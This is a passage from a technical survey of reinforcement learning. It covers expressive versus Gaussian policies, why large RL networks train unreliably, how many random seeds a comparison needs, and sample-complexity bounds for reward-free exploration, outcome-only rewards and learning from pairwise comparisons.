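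To choose an action, the agent samples several from the base policy, edits each one, and takes the action with the highest estimated Q-value among the originals and the edited versions. At the obstacle, the base policy might propose −0.8 and 1.1, the editor would move each a little further from the obstacle, and the estimated Q-values would determine whether the agent goes left or right. The base policy continues to train by imitation as the agent's own actions are added to the data, so it improves indirectly.

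Dong, Li and colleagues tested EXPO on 12 tasks that give a reward only for success, such as leading a four-legged robot through a maze or threading a needle with a robot arm. On average it needed a third to a half as much experience as earlier methods. When they removed the editor, a robot hand learning to spin a pen settled on a much worse policy, because the base policy had no way to explore beyond its data. Learning was also slower when the agent used the best-of-several choice only to act and not to compute the targets for the Q-function.

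EXPO's performance depends on the data it starts from. On a task where a robot arm fits a tool onto a square peg, its final success rate was higher when pure imitation did better on the same demonstrations. A version with an entropy bonus reached near-perfect success even with demonstrations from which imitation succeeded less than 10% of the time. EXPO also takes a lot of computation because it draws many actions for every training example.

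### Where a well-tuned Gaussian keeps up

Nahim and colleagues collected results from several papers:

| Benchmark | Gaussian | Richer |
|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, recorded data (9 tasks) | ReBRAC 88.5 | Diffusion-QL 88.0 |
| Mazes, recorded data (6 tasks) | ReBRAC 76.8 | FQL 84 |
| OGBench (50 tasks) | ReBRAC 31.0 | FQL 43.8 |
| Simulated control, learning online (10 tasks) | PPO 667.8 | FPO 759.3, DPPO 652.5 |

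They suggest that richer policies help most when the data contain several distinct ways of doing a task, as in the mazes, and little when the data mostly show one way of walking. The maze comparison combines results from papers with different protocols. In the last row, FPO trains a flow policy and DPPO a diffusion policy, both with variants of PPO. FPO beat both DPPO and PPO on eight of the ten tasks, but its average lead over PPO, about 92 points, is only slightly larger than the uncertainty (the two standard errors are 66 and 45). On eight further simulated-robot tasks, Yang and colleagues found that PolicyFlow at least matched a Gaussian policy trained with PPO, but the difference was statistically significant on only three. PolicyFlow's training updates took up to twice as long.

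Most of these comparisons change both the training method and the distribution. On OGBench's first protocol, flow policies scored from 16.0 to 54.4 depending on how they were trained, a wider range than the gap between the best Gaussian and best flow policies. *Value Flows* (2025) is a cleaner test because it swapped the type of policy within one method. On four robot-hand tasks, where the data came mostly from a skilled policy, replacing the flow policy with a Gaussian one raised average performance by 10%, enough to match ReBRAC. The suggested reason is that a flexible policy is hard to fit to such narrow data and sometimes produces actions unlike any in it.

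## Why larger policy networks can train unreliably

Making a network deeper or wider enlarges the policy class, but as with the richer policies in the last section, the gain can be lost in training. Larger networks usually do better in supervised learning, where they learn from fixed examples with known answers, but they have often done worse in reinforcement learning. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning networks for tasks with numerical states usually have two to five layers, while language models can have hundreds.

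### What unreliable training looks like

Chance affects every training run through the network's initial weights, the actions the agent tries and the transitions that follow. On a computer, a number called the random seed determines all three. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained two algorithms, PPO and SAC, with 100 seeds on each of 59 simulated control tasks. SAC trains a Gaussian policy with gradients from a Q-network and adds a bonus for unpredictable actions. When the task was to swing up a pendulum, 30% of the PPO runs failed. When the task was to make a two-legged figure stand, PPO's scores ranged from about 200 to 900 out of 1,000.

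They measure the spread as the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs, as a share of the range of possible scores. In their supervised learning experiments, the gap was never more than 5%. The table also includes TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, which learn a model of the environment and plan with it:

| Algorithm | Median score, % of maximum (48 tasks) | Gap between 5th and 95th percentile (21 tasks) |
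|---|---|---|
| PPO | 29 | 29% |
| SAC | 26 | 20% |
| TD-MPC | 40 | 12% |
| TD-MPC2 | 41 | 18% |

The last column leaves out tasks where even the good runs of some algorithm scored below 200, because runs that all fail have a small spread.

A run can also do well for a while and then collapse. In *No Representation, No Trust* (2024), PPO's performance collapsed during training in three of six Atari games and three of four simulated robot tasks. Later work has linked such collapses to the policy becoming less random.

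A third weakness is poor behaviour in rarely visited states, which may not show in the average score. This matters if the agent later starts from such a state or has to reach a goal it wasn't trained on.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Comparing two training methods is like telling two coins apart, with each training run as a flip. Suppose the standard deviation between seeds is σ and one method is better by Δ. To detect the difference 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each method needs about

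2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ² ≈ 16 × σ²/Δ² runs.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, gives 16 runs per method as the number needed to detect a gain of 5 percentage points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points, when σ is 5 points.

Few researchers run that many. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that 3 to 10 runs per task were usual. They ran five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, and a median score needed 50 to 100 runs before its uncertainty was small. Instead of the median, they recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarter of all runs and averages the rest. To show its uncertainty, they randomly resample each task's runs many times, recompute the mean each time and report the range that covers 95% of the results.

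More recent tests confirm that three runs are too few. In *CRAX* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks for safe reinforcement learning, the 95% interval had an average width of about 90% with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. With three runs, the intervals overlapped too much to rank the methods. On two tasks, the first three runs gave similar results by chance, but the next 17 gave different ones.

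These intervals describe the uncertainty of an average, and Tanaka and Mahmood point out that they shrink with more runs while the spread between runs stays the same. The interquartile mean can also hide failures. If 30 of 100 runs on a task fail, it discards 25 of those 30. A fair test of reliability also has to report the failure rate or the 5th percentile, which takes many runs. A method that fails 30% of the time will show no failures in three runs about one time in three. For a method that fails 10% of the time, it takes about 30 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

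In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), language models wrote new learning algorithms. One of these either solved a task, scoring about −130, or failed, scoring exactly −200. It averaged −178.6 over three seeds and −144.9 over ten, two of which failed. If the true failure rate is 20%, at least two of three runs will fail about one time in ten. Picking the best of many candidates has the opposite effect and makes the winner's score look too good, because the winner was probably lucky. When the researchers retested the winning programs, the scores fell on seven of nine tasks.

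Extra seeds don't remove every kind of noise. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separates the effects of training seeds, test maps and chance during the test episodes, which call for more seeds, more maps and more test episodes respectively. Comparing two methods on the same seeds can also help. If both face the same random events, their scores tend to rise and fall together, so *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) uses the difference within each pair to cancel part of the noise.

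### The data shift as the policy changes

A reinforcement learner collects its own data, so the mixture of states it trains on changes as its policy changes. Once a robot has learned to leave the first room, for example, most of its photographs come from the second. In supervised learning, the examples normally stay the same, and the learner can shuffle them so that every batch has a similar mixture.

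In *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing data alone causes trouble by introducing it into supervised learning. They trained networks to sort photographs into ten classes and periodically shuffled the labels, so the networks had to learn a new assignment. With fixed labels, shallow and deep networks all learned well. With shuffled labels, the shallow networks partly recovered after each change, but the deeper ones did not. Changing data can therefore harm large networks even without rewards or exploration.

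### The targets move with the network

A Q-network's training targets include its own estimate of the next state's value, as in fitted Q-iteration, so they depend on the network's predictions, unlike the labels in supervised learning.

Suppose a network has a single weight w and predicts a value of w for state 1 and 2w for state 2. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 ends the episode, and neither gives a reward, so both true values are 0. If w starts at 1 and γ = 0.99, the target for state 1 is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. Raising w towards this target also raises the prediction for state 2, which raises the next target. With a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred such updates bring w to about 11,000. An update on state 2 would reduce w by 40%, so the estimates shrink towards 0 if the learner trains on both states equally often. If it rarely trains on state 2, the estimates grow without limit. A table avoids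 this problem because it stores the two values separately.

Many algorithms compute their targets from a delayed copy of the network, which slows this feedback but doesn't remove it. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) observed the feedback with SAC in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on three simulated robot tasks and added random noise to the observations or the actions, with five seeds per setting. When a four-legged robot had to learn to run with the most observation noise, the largest Q-values grew sharply and training never recovered.

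### Gradients fade or explode

A learner trains a network by passing the gradient back through every layer, and the layers' effects multiply, as with the steps of a flow policy. If each layer keeps 80% of the gradient, less than a millionth is left after 64 layers, and the first layers hardly learn. In supervised learning, good initial weights and normalisation usually prevent this. In the photograph experiment, gradients kept their size in networks of every depth and width while the labels were fixed, but shrank in deeper and wider ones once the labels changed. Creus Castanyer and colleagues found the same pattern in Atari games, where the gradients and scores of a value-based learner called PQN collapsed as they added layers.

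Gradients can also become too large. A Gaussian policy has to lower its standard deviation σ to act precisely, and Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) prove in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that this makes PPO harder to train. Under mild conditions, the gradient's size grows at least like 1/σ and the objective's curvature like 1/σ². If σ falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the gradient becomes about 10 times larger and the curvature about 100 times. Plain gradient descent is stable only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the curvature, so a rate that worked early in training can later make every update overshoot. This may explain late collapse. Grieco and colleagues suggest reducing the learning rate in proportion to σ². A supervised network trained on squared error doesn't have this problem, because its loss contains no σ that shrinks during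 training.

### Networks lose the ability to learn

After long training, a network may adapt to new data more slowly than a fresh one would, which researchers call plasticity loss. Bordne and Biedenkapp measure it by training the network to reproduce its current outputs with a random offset added to each. They define plasticity as the share of the initial error that the network removes in a fixed number of training steps.

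One sign of plasticity loss is a growing number of units that output almost nothing for any input. In a common type of network, an inactive unit blocks the gradient, so it can't recover. According to *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), curing plasticity loss should improve performance on both old and new data, whereas reducing overfitting usually worsens the fit to the training data. A supervised network that trains once on a fixed data set rarely needs its plasticity afterwards.

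A simple remedy for plasticity loss is to reset the network to random weights from time to time and retrain it on the data collected so far. In Bordne and Biedenkapp's experiments, resets every 200,000 steps helped on the two harder tasks, and their average advantage grew with observation noise. The networks lost most of their plasticity very early in training, although on the easiest task noise kept them more plastic. The worst failure was runaway growth of Q-values, while plasticity loss alone mostly caused gradual declines.

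Researchers don't agree on what causes plasticity loss. Grieco and colleagues note that many of the proposed causes have counterexamples. In their experiments with PPO, existing remedies seemed to work by changing σ indirectly.

### Keeping gradients healthy in large networks

Creus Castanyer and colleagues made two changes to PQN. They connected the features extracted from the image directly to every later layer, so that the gradient could reach the feature extractor without passing through all the layers between. They also replaced the usual optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, with Kron, which takes curvature into account. Together the changes improved PQN in 90% of 57 Atari games, with three seeds per game and a median improvement of 83%. They also improved PPO in 84% of the games, with a median improvement of 31%.

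Both changes also helped several methods that learn from fixed data, where the states don't shift. Most of the original methods failed to guide a humanoid robot through a giant maze, but several became nearly perfect with the changes. The targets still move even with fixed data, so shifting data can't be the only reason large networks fail.

Layer normalisation rescales the signals in each layer to a standard size. Tanaka and Mahmood applied it to PPO and SAC, alone and together with a second normalisation just before the output. For PPO, it generally reduced the spread between runs or raised the scores, but for SAC, the spread mostly stayed the same or grew.

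Transformers, the networks behind language models, split their input into tokens and compute attention weights that determine how much each token influences the others. In *TQL*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) used transformers as Q-networks to learn from recorded robot data. As the networks grew, their attention concentrated on a handful of tokens, and in one case the success rate fell from 46% to 6%. After the researchers added a term to the training objective that keeps attention more evenly spread, performance rose by up to 43% from the smallest network to the largest, while earlier methods got worse with size.

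### Policy and value networks need different wiring

Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separately enlarged an agent's policy network, value network and encoder, which turns observations into features. They compared dense networks with sparse ones, which lack 60% of the connections. A fixed sparse network loses a random set of connections at the start of training. In a changing sparse network, the learner regularly removes the connections with the smallest weights and adds new ones where the gradient is large. They averaged each result over eight seeds on two difficult tasks, making a simulated dog and a simulated humanoid run.

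| Network | What it learns from | Best wiring when large |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | rewards and next states that the agent observed | dense |
| Value network | targets that move with its own estimates | sparse, changing |
| Policy network | gradients from the value network | sparse, fixed |

These differences match the mechanisms above. The value network trains on moving targets and lost the most plasticity, and new connections restore some of it. The policy network lost less plasticity, and rewiring it during training made it unstable. The encoder learns from real observations, much like a supervised network, and didn't need sparse wiring.

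Wiring made little difference at the usual network size. Network design mattered more than wiring at every size, especially layer normalisation and residual connections. Residual connections add a block's input to its output, so the gradient can bypass the block. The original agent failed completely with 362 million parameters. Residual connections prevented this failure, and choosing the best wiring for each part raised the scores further.

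### When a thousand layers help

The strongest evidence for depth comes from Wang and colleagues. They trained agents to reach a given goal, such as a position in a maze, without demonstrations or designed rewards. Agents with networks of up to 64 layers spent 2 to 5 times as long near the goal as agents with the usual 4 layers in tasks with a robot arm, more than 20 times as long in long mazes and more than 50 times as long in some humanoid tasks. Performance often jumped at a particular depth. A humanoid threw itself towards the goal with a 4-layer network, walked with 16 layers and vaulted over a wall with 256. In one maze, performance was still improving at 1,024 layers.

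These gains depended on several conditions:

- **A stable target.** The value network learned to recognise which goal states came from the same episode as a given state and action. This is a classification problem whose answers come from the data. Methods with moving targets, including SAC, gained nothing beyond 4 layers in the same tasks.
- **Network design.** The networks used residual connections and layer normalisation.
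- **Good data.** Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on data collected by a third. When the collecting network was deep, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one. When it was shallow and explored poorly, both did badly.
- **Fresh data.** In preliminary tests on recorded data, extra depth brought little or no gain.

Deeper networks also behaved better in unfamiliar situations. In one maze, Wang and colleagues trained agents only on goals at most 3 units from the start, then tested them on goals up to 6 units away. Networks with 4 layers reached only the nearest test goal, while those with 64 layers sometimes reached the farthest.

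It is hard to predict from such results how much a larger network will help elsewhere. In supervised learning, error falls along a smooth curve as the network and dataset grow, and researchers can extrapolate that curve. Ma, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling DRL for Decision Making*, survey ways to scale up data, networks and training in reinforcement learning, and find very few studies of such curves. Those studies report similar regularities, but only for selected environments and algorithms. The three kinds of scaling also interact. In Wang and colleagues' humanoid task, larger training batches made little difference to a 4-layer network but helped a 64-layer one.

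### Is expressivity to blame?

Expressivity itself may cause these failures, because a larger network can represent more bad policies and wrong value functions. The failures may instead come from the network's design and the optimizer, and be fixable.

The optimizer experiments favour the second explanation. Deep PQN networks that collapsed with the usual optimizer learned well with Kron, even without the direct connections to later layers. Changing the optimizer doesn't change what a network can represent, so expressivity alone can't explain the collapse.

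*Online Training and Pruning of Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (Guenter and Sideris, 2025) removed units from large SAC networks during training, reducing them to about 40% of their original size with little loss in performance. The pruned networks did better than networks of similar size trained from scratch. The small networks could therefore represent better policies than training from scratch found, and starting with a larger network made those policies easier to find.

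The success of sparse wiring doesn't show that smaller classes are safer. Removing connections does make the class smaller, which seems to support the first explanation, but the sparse networks that worked were still far larger than the usual ones. Expressivity does add data error, described in the last section, that no optimizer can remove.

The drop in average scores that often comes with larger networks seems to be mostly a problem of design and optimization. There is less evidence about the spread between runs. The Atari results for PQN rest on three seeds per game, enough to show an average gain over 57 games but too few to show that bad runs became rarer. Tanaka and Mahmood ran enough seeds to measure the spread, but they didn't test larger networks. Measuring the spread for larger networks would take about 100 runs per task at each network size, and Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge that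 their method is hard to apply when a single run is very expensive, as with large language models.

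## Learning when the reward is unknown

The learners in the earlier sections mostly knew the reward or observed it after every action. Real projects often have neither. Engineers may revise a robot's reward many times before it behaves as they want, a doctor may learn only at the end of a course of treatment whether it worked, and nobody can write a formula for a good essay. Four different situations go by the name of an unknown reward, and they differ greatly in cost:

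| What the learner receives | Example | Effect on the number of samples |
|---|---|---|
| the reward of each action, once it has tried it | a robot finds out that a handover pays 1 | hardly any |
| transitions only, with the reward supplied later | engineers map a building before choosing the robot's jobs | up to S times as many |
| one total per episode | a patient's health after a course of treatment | often about H times as many, sometimes exponentially many |
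| human comparisons or demonstrations | people pick the better of two answers | often similar to totals, but part of the reward stays undetermined |

### Seeing the reward on each visit

A tabular learner has to visit every important state-action pair many times to find out where it leads, and the same visits reveal its reward. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore note that learning the reward is typically not what makes the problem statistically hard.

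The average reward is also easier to estimate than the average value of the next state. If each step gives a reward between 0 and 1 and 20 steps remain, the value of the next state can be between 0 and 20. After 100 visits to a state-action pair, the typical error is at most 0.05 for the average reward and at most 1 for the average next-state value.

### Exploring before there is a reward

Jin and colleagues also set out the harder problem of reward-free exploration. The learner first runs episodes in which it observes states and actions but no reward. It then receives a reward function and must produce a policy within ε of the best without running more episodes. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must succeed for every possible reward function at once.

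Their algorithm goes as follows:

1. For each state s and step h, the learner pretends that being in s at step h pays 1 and everything else pays nothing. It runs an ordinary algorithm for known rewards on this pretend task and keeps all the policies that the algorithm used.
2. It changes each of those policies so that the agent picks a random action when it reaches s at step h.
3. It runs policies drawn at random from the whole collection and records the transitions.
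4. It estimates the transition probabilities from the recorded frequencies.
5. When the reward arrives, it solves the Bellman equations for the estimated environment with that reward.

The office robot has 20 states and 5 steps, so there are 100 pretend tasks, one for each state and step, such as being in the office with the letter at step 4. The best policy for a pretend task reaches the chosen state at the chosen step most often, so together these policies reach every state the agent can reach.

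The algorithm ignores a nearly unreachable state at a given step, meaning one that no policy reaches with probability above ε/(2SH²). There are at most SH such state-step pairs, and each visit to one can lose at most H in reward, so ignoring them all loses at most SH × ε/(2SH²) × H = ε/2 in expected reward. For the robot with ε = 0.1, the threshold is one episode in ten thousand. For every other state and step, no policy takes an action there more than 2SAH times as often as it appears in the data, which is 800 times if the robot has four actions.

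### Why serving every reward costs an extra factor of S

When the reward is known, the polling argument lets the learner estimate the average value of the next state from a few samples, as long as the values don't depend on the data. In reward-free exploration, the values depend on a reward that is given only after the data are collected, and the guarantee must hold for every possible reward, including the one for which the data are most misleading.

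Suppose an action leads to one of 10,000 next states with equal probability, and the learner samples it 10,000 times. If the reward is fixed before sampling, at 1 in half of the next states and 0 in the rest, the learner's estimate of the average reward is typically off by 0.005. But about 37% of the states will not have been sampled. If the reward is instead chosen after sampling, to be 1 in exactly those states and 0 elsewhere, the average is about 0.37, while the learner estimates 0.

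To be safe against every reward, the learner has to get the whole distribution of next states right. There are 2ˢ ways to label S states with a value of 0 or 1, and the polling argument has to hold for all of them at once. Its cost grows with the logarithm of the number of cases divided by δ, so each state-action pair needs about

log(2ˢ/δ)/ε² ≈ (0.7 · S + log(1/δ))/ε² samples,

compared with log(1/δ)/ε² for a single fixed value function. Over SA pairs, and leaving out the horizon, the total is about S²A/ε² instead of SA/ε².

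Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, obtain a bound of this form, SAH⁴ · (S + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes, with a simpler algorithm. It keeps an upper limit on the error of its Q-value for each state-action pair, under any policy and any reward. It computes this limit with a recursion like UCB-VI's, but with the rewards removed and the bonuses kept. In each episode, the learner heads for the pairs where the limit is largest, and it stops when the limit at the starting state falls to ε/2.

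Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the extra factor. Their proof uses a starting state whose A actions lead to many possible final states with nearly equal probabilities. Each action makes some final states more likely by a relative amount of ε, in a pattern the learner doesn't know. These patterns can be worked out from the learner's policies for suitably chosen rewards on the final states, so the learner must have learned them. With n final states, each action has exponentially many possible patterns, and identifying the right one takes about n bits of information. One sample provides only about ε² bits, so each action needs about n/ε² samples.

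The full construction puts n such states at the end of a tree. If one of them has a reward of 1, any good policy must go there. Since the reward could be at any of them, the learner must know the patterns at all n, which takes n × A × n/ε² samples. The sample count for the earlier tree of gambles had one factor of S because the agent could gamble in many places, and this one has a second because each gamble can also end in many places.

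### Naming the candidates in advance

Often the reward isn't completely open. Engineers may have a list of N candidate rewards and want data that serve all of them. For each candidate, the polling argument applies as it does for a single known reward. It now has to hold for N cases at once instead of 2ˢ, so log(2ˢ/δ) shrinks to log(N/δ). With S = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the relevant factor is:

| Rewards the data must serve | Factor |
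|---|---|
| one | log(1/δ) = 4.6 |
| 1,000 fixed in advance | log(1,000/δ) = 11.5 |
| all possible rewards | log(2ˢ/δ) = 698 |

Exploring for a thousand candidate rewards takes two and a half times as many samples as exploring for one, and exploring for all possible rewards takes 150 times as many. Researchers call learning with a fixed list of candidates reward-agnostic exploration. If the list has a single entry, the reward is fixed but the agent doesn't see it until exploration ends. Jin and colleagues left open whether this case still requires the extra factor of S. It doesn't, so in the worst case, and for small enough ε, seeing the reward while exploring barely reduces the number of samples needed.

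The log N argument requires the list of rewards to be fixed before the data come in. If engineers train a robot, dislike what it does and adjust the reward, each new reward depends on the old data, so the argument no longer applies. The guarantee of Jin and colleagues still applies, because it holds for any number of rewards chosen this way.

### The 2026 bounds

Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, settle how the number of episodes needed to find a near-optimal policy for every reward depends on the horizon. If rewards are at most 1 per step and transitions may differ by step, every algorithm needs at least about H³S²A/ε² episodes in the worst case, and an algorithm from 2021 achieves that rate. Their lower-bound proof lets the agent wait before it enters the tree, as in the earlier tree of gambles, so the learner must know the patterns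 for each step separately.

They also improve the bound for a fixed list whose length is polynomial in S, A and H. An earlier algorithm, from 2024, had the best possible leading term, H³SA/ε², but also a second term of about H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε. Ridel and Cohen reduce the second term to H⁴S²A/ε. For a robot with 20 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of episodes are:

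| Guarantee | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| one known reward, leading term only | 10⁶ | 10¹⁰ |
| a fixed list (2024) | 6 × 10¹² | 6 × 10¹⁴ |
| a fixed list (2026) | 1.1 × 10⁷ | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ |
| every reward (2021 algorithm) | 2 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ |

At ε = 0.1, the second term dominates the 2026 bound, and fixing the list saves only about half the samples. The full factor-of-S saving appears only at much higher precision. Nobody knows whether a better algorithm could achieve it at coarse precision.

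The improvement comes from replacing the separate pretend tasks with a single run in which the pretend reward keeps changing. The reward for a state-action pair is 1/(c + the number of visits so far), where c is a constant. This encourages the agent to try the pairs it has visited least, and every episode adds to the same data. Once the real reward is revealed, the learner can no longer collect data to correct an estimate that is too high. It therefore subtracts a penalty from the estimated values of rarely sampled pairs, where UCB-VI adds a bonus, and so avoids actions it has little data on.

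The choice of pretend reward matters because, as Viteri and colleagues showed, some rewards for changes in the agent's beliefs favour learning in stages. Suppose the reward is the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities, and the agent considers two possible environments equally likely. If it learns the truth at once, each probability moves by 0.5 and the reward is 1. If it instead gets weak evidence that moves each probability by 0.25 at a time, up or down with equal chance, its total reward over three updates averages 1.25, although half the time it still doesn't know which environment it is in.

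Zhang, Du and Ji (2020) prove in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* that about S²A/ε² episodes suffice for every reward, with only a logarithmic dependence on the horizon H, if an episode's rewards total at most 1 and the transitions are the same at every step. On that reward scale, Ridel and Cohen's bound becomes HS²A/ε², with the extra factor of H arising because transitions can differ from step to step.

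Steier estimates that exploring once for every possible reward becomes worthwhile at about S tasks, where S is the number of states, because exploring afresh takes SA samples per task. That is 20 tasks for the office robot, but a million for a robot with a million states. This estimate assumes that engineers would otherwise start from scratch for each task. If they can list the N tasks beforehand, they can share one data set across them, which multiplies the samples needed by only about log N and should save samples after far fewer tasks.

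### When there are too many states for a table

A factor of S² in the number of samples is too large when S is exponential, so this setting calls for function approximation. In a linear Markov decision process, each state-action pair has d known features, and both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in them. This is a stronger assumption than assuming only that the optimal Q-function is linear, which isn't enough to make learning tractable.

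*Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues, 2022) shows that about d²H⁵/ε² episodes then suffice for every linear reward, plus a term that matters less as ε shrinks. It also proves that some environments need at least about d²H²/ε² episodes even with a single known reward. In the worst case, the two problems therefore need about the same number of episodes, apart from powers of H, and neither bound depends on S.

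This result is consistent with the tabular one. The learner above failed on a reward that was 1 in exactly the states it had never visited. A linear reward has only d parameters, so it generally can't single out an arbitrary set of states, and the guarantee has to cover far fewer value functions. If the features describe every state-action pair separately, then d = SA, and d² is at least as large as the S²A in the reward-free tabular bound. The guarantee also doesn't cover later rewards that the features can't express, so the choice of features limits the tasks.

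The lower-order term, d^(9/2)H⁶/ε, can exceed the leading term in practice. For d = 10, H = 20 and ε = 0.1, it is about 2 × 10¹³ episodes, while the leading term is about 3 × 10¹⁰.

### Exploration by coverage

Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability*, go beyond linear features. They turn exploration into an objective that a learner can optimize without any reward. It looks for a mixture p of policies whose data cover every other policy well. Write dₕ(s, a; p) for the probability that the mixture visits a pair at step h, and let c be a small positive number. The objective, L1-Coverage, is

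Ψ(p) = the largest, over all policies π, of the average of dₕ(s, a; π) / (dₕ(s, a; p) + c · dₕ(s, a; π)),

where the average runs over the pairs that π itself visits. Smaller is better. The term with c caps each ratio at 1/c, so a pair that the mixture never reaches counts as badly covered but not infinitely so.

In the earlier coverability example, policy A visits pairs 1 and 2 half the time each, and policy B visits pairs 2 and 3 half the time each. If the mixture consists of A alone and c = 0.01, the ratios for B are about 1 on pair 2 and 100 on pair 3, so Ψ is about 50. If the mixture runs A and B equally often, the ratios for either policy are about 1 on pair 2 and 2 on its other pair, so Ψ is about 1.5, which is the coverability of the example.

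Amortila and colleagues prove that the best achievable Ψ never exceeds coverability, so it is at most 40 for the robot with ten rooms, four actions and a camera, however many photographs there are. Data from such a mixture suffice for fitted Q-iteration with any reward chosen later, as long as the function class meets its usual requirements.

The learner builds the mixture one policy at a time. Each new policy maximises a reward that is high where the earlier policies rarely go. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so the learner can try PPO or DQN on it. If the learner doesn't know the environment, it estimates a model, computes a mixture that covers the model, runs that mixture in the real environment, and re-estimates the model from the new data. Either the mixture also covers the real environment or the new data reveal an error in the model.

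Writing C for coverability and |M| for the number of candidate models, one of which must be correct, the number of episodes is about

H⁸ · C³ · log|M| / c⁴.

This is the first guarantee for reward-free exploration under low coverability that is efficient in both samples and computation, provided the learner can fit models and plan in them. But with H = 20, C = 40 and c = 0.1, the sample bound is about 10¹⁹ before the logarithmic factor. Amortila and colleagues expect that others can improve it. A model-free version needs weaker assumptions about the function class but a stricter form of coverability.

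### One total at the end of the episode

Sometimes every step contributes to the reward, but the learner sees only the sum. Suppose the office robot delivers a letter and a cup of coffee in one episode and learns only that it earned 1. The reward could have come from the letter, the coffee or both. An episode with only one delivery would help to show which.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this problem with function approximation. If rewards total at most 1 per episode, their algorithm needs about

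H³ · C_cov · log N / ε² episodes,

where N measures the size of the function classes. That is H times what GOLF needs when it sees every reward. In the picture problem with ten rooms and 20 steps, the time at a million episodes per second would rise from two and a half hours to about two days. The assumptions are also stronger. The learner needs a class of candidate reward functions that contains the true one, and completeness has to hold for every candidate reward.

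In each round, the algorithm picks a reward function and a Q-function that together predict a high value at the start, roughly obey the Bellman equations and match the observed total rewards. It then runs H episodes. In episode h, it follows the new policy for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy for any remaining steps. The difference in average total reward between successive episodes is the contribution of one more step of the new policy. Running H episodes per round accounts for the extra factor of H.

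It may seem easier to fit a reward function to the totals first and then plan with it, but that can fail completely. Suppose every episode begins with a compulsory step, after which the agent chooses A or B. Two candidate reward functions are:

| | Compulsory step | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Alternative | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

An agent that has only tried A has always seen a total of 0.5, which fits both functions. If the fitting procedure returns the alternative, A looks better than B, so the agent keeps choosing A and never gets data that would correct the mistake. A joint search selects the true function because it fits equally well and predicts a higher total, so the agent tries B. Chen, Jia and colleagues show that a learner that separates the two stages can keep repeating such a mistake and, in the worst case, need infinitely many samples.

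If transitions are deterministic, the learner doesn't need a class of reward functions. The reward of a step then equals the Q-value of the action minus the value of the next state, so any candidate Q-function implies a total reward for each episode, which the learner can compare with the observed total. Realizability is enough, without completeness, and the learner needs only one episode per round.

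A learner that sees only the total reward can also miss information that the individual rewards contain. Suppose x measures how close an action is to a hidden direction in d-dimensional space. The first reward rises with x and the second falls by the same amount, except when x is large. Either reward alone shows the learner whether it is getting closer. Their sum stays constant until x is large, and in high dimensions random actions almost never get that close.

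Chen, Jia and colleagues prove that such cases exist even with two steps and known transitions. In their class of problems, about d²/ε² episodes are enough if the learner sees each reward, but the number grows exponentially in d if it sees only the totals. The coverability of these problems must also be exponential in d, because otherwise the bound above would contradict this result. So guarantees based on how far policies can spread mostly still hold when the learner sees only totals, but guarantees based on a simple form of the reward may not.

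### Learning from comparisons

People often find it hard to give a score but easy to say which of two results is better. The usual model of such judgements comes from Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. If two results have true rewards r₁ and r₂, a person prefers the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

If two options have equal rewards, each is preferred with probability 50%. The better option is preferred with probability 73% if the rewards differ by 1, and 52.5% if they differ by 0.1. Near equality, a difference of Δ shifts the probability by only about Δ/4, so by the coin argument, detecting the difference takes about 16/Δ² comparisons, or 1,600 for Δ = 0.1.

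Very large differences in reward are hard to measure because the worse result almost never wins. With a difference of 10, it wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, and with a difference of 12, about once in 163,000. Tens of thousands of comparisons would usually look the same in both cases. This is one reason guarantees for learning from comparisons can contain exponential factors. For rewards that are linear in d features, the monograph by Chen and colleagues gives a regret bound that grows with √(dT) over T rounds, but with a factor of exp(2r_max + r_max/β). Here r_max is the maximum size of the reward, and β is the weight of a penalty for deviating from a reference policy. With β = 1, the factor is about 400 for r_max = 2 and over three million for r_max = 5.

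Comparisons between answers to the same question can't determine the whole reward, because adding 5 to the reward of every answer to that question changes no comparison. This is harmless if the learner only wants the best answer to each question. But an optimistic learner looks for reward functions that give a high return, and this kind of shift raises the return without any evidence. Measuring the return relative to a reference policy fixes the problem because the shift cancels.

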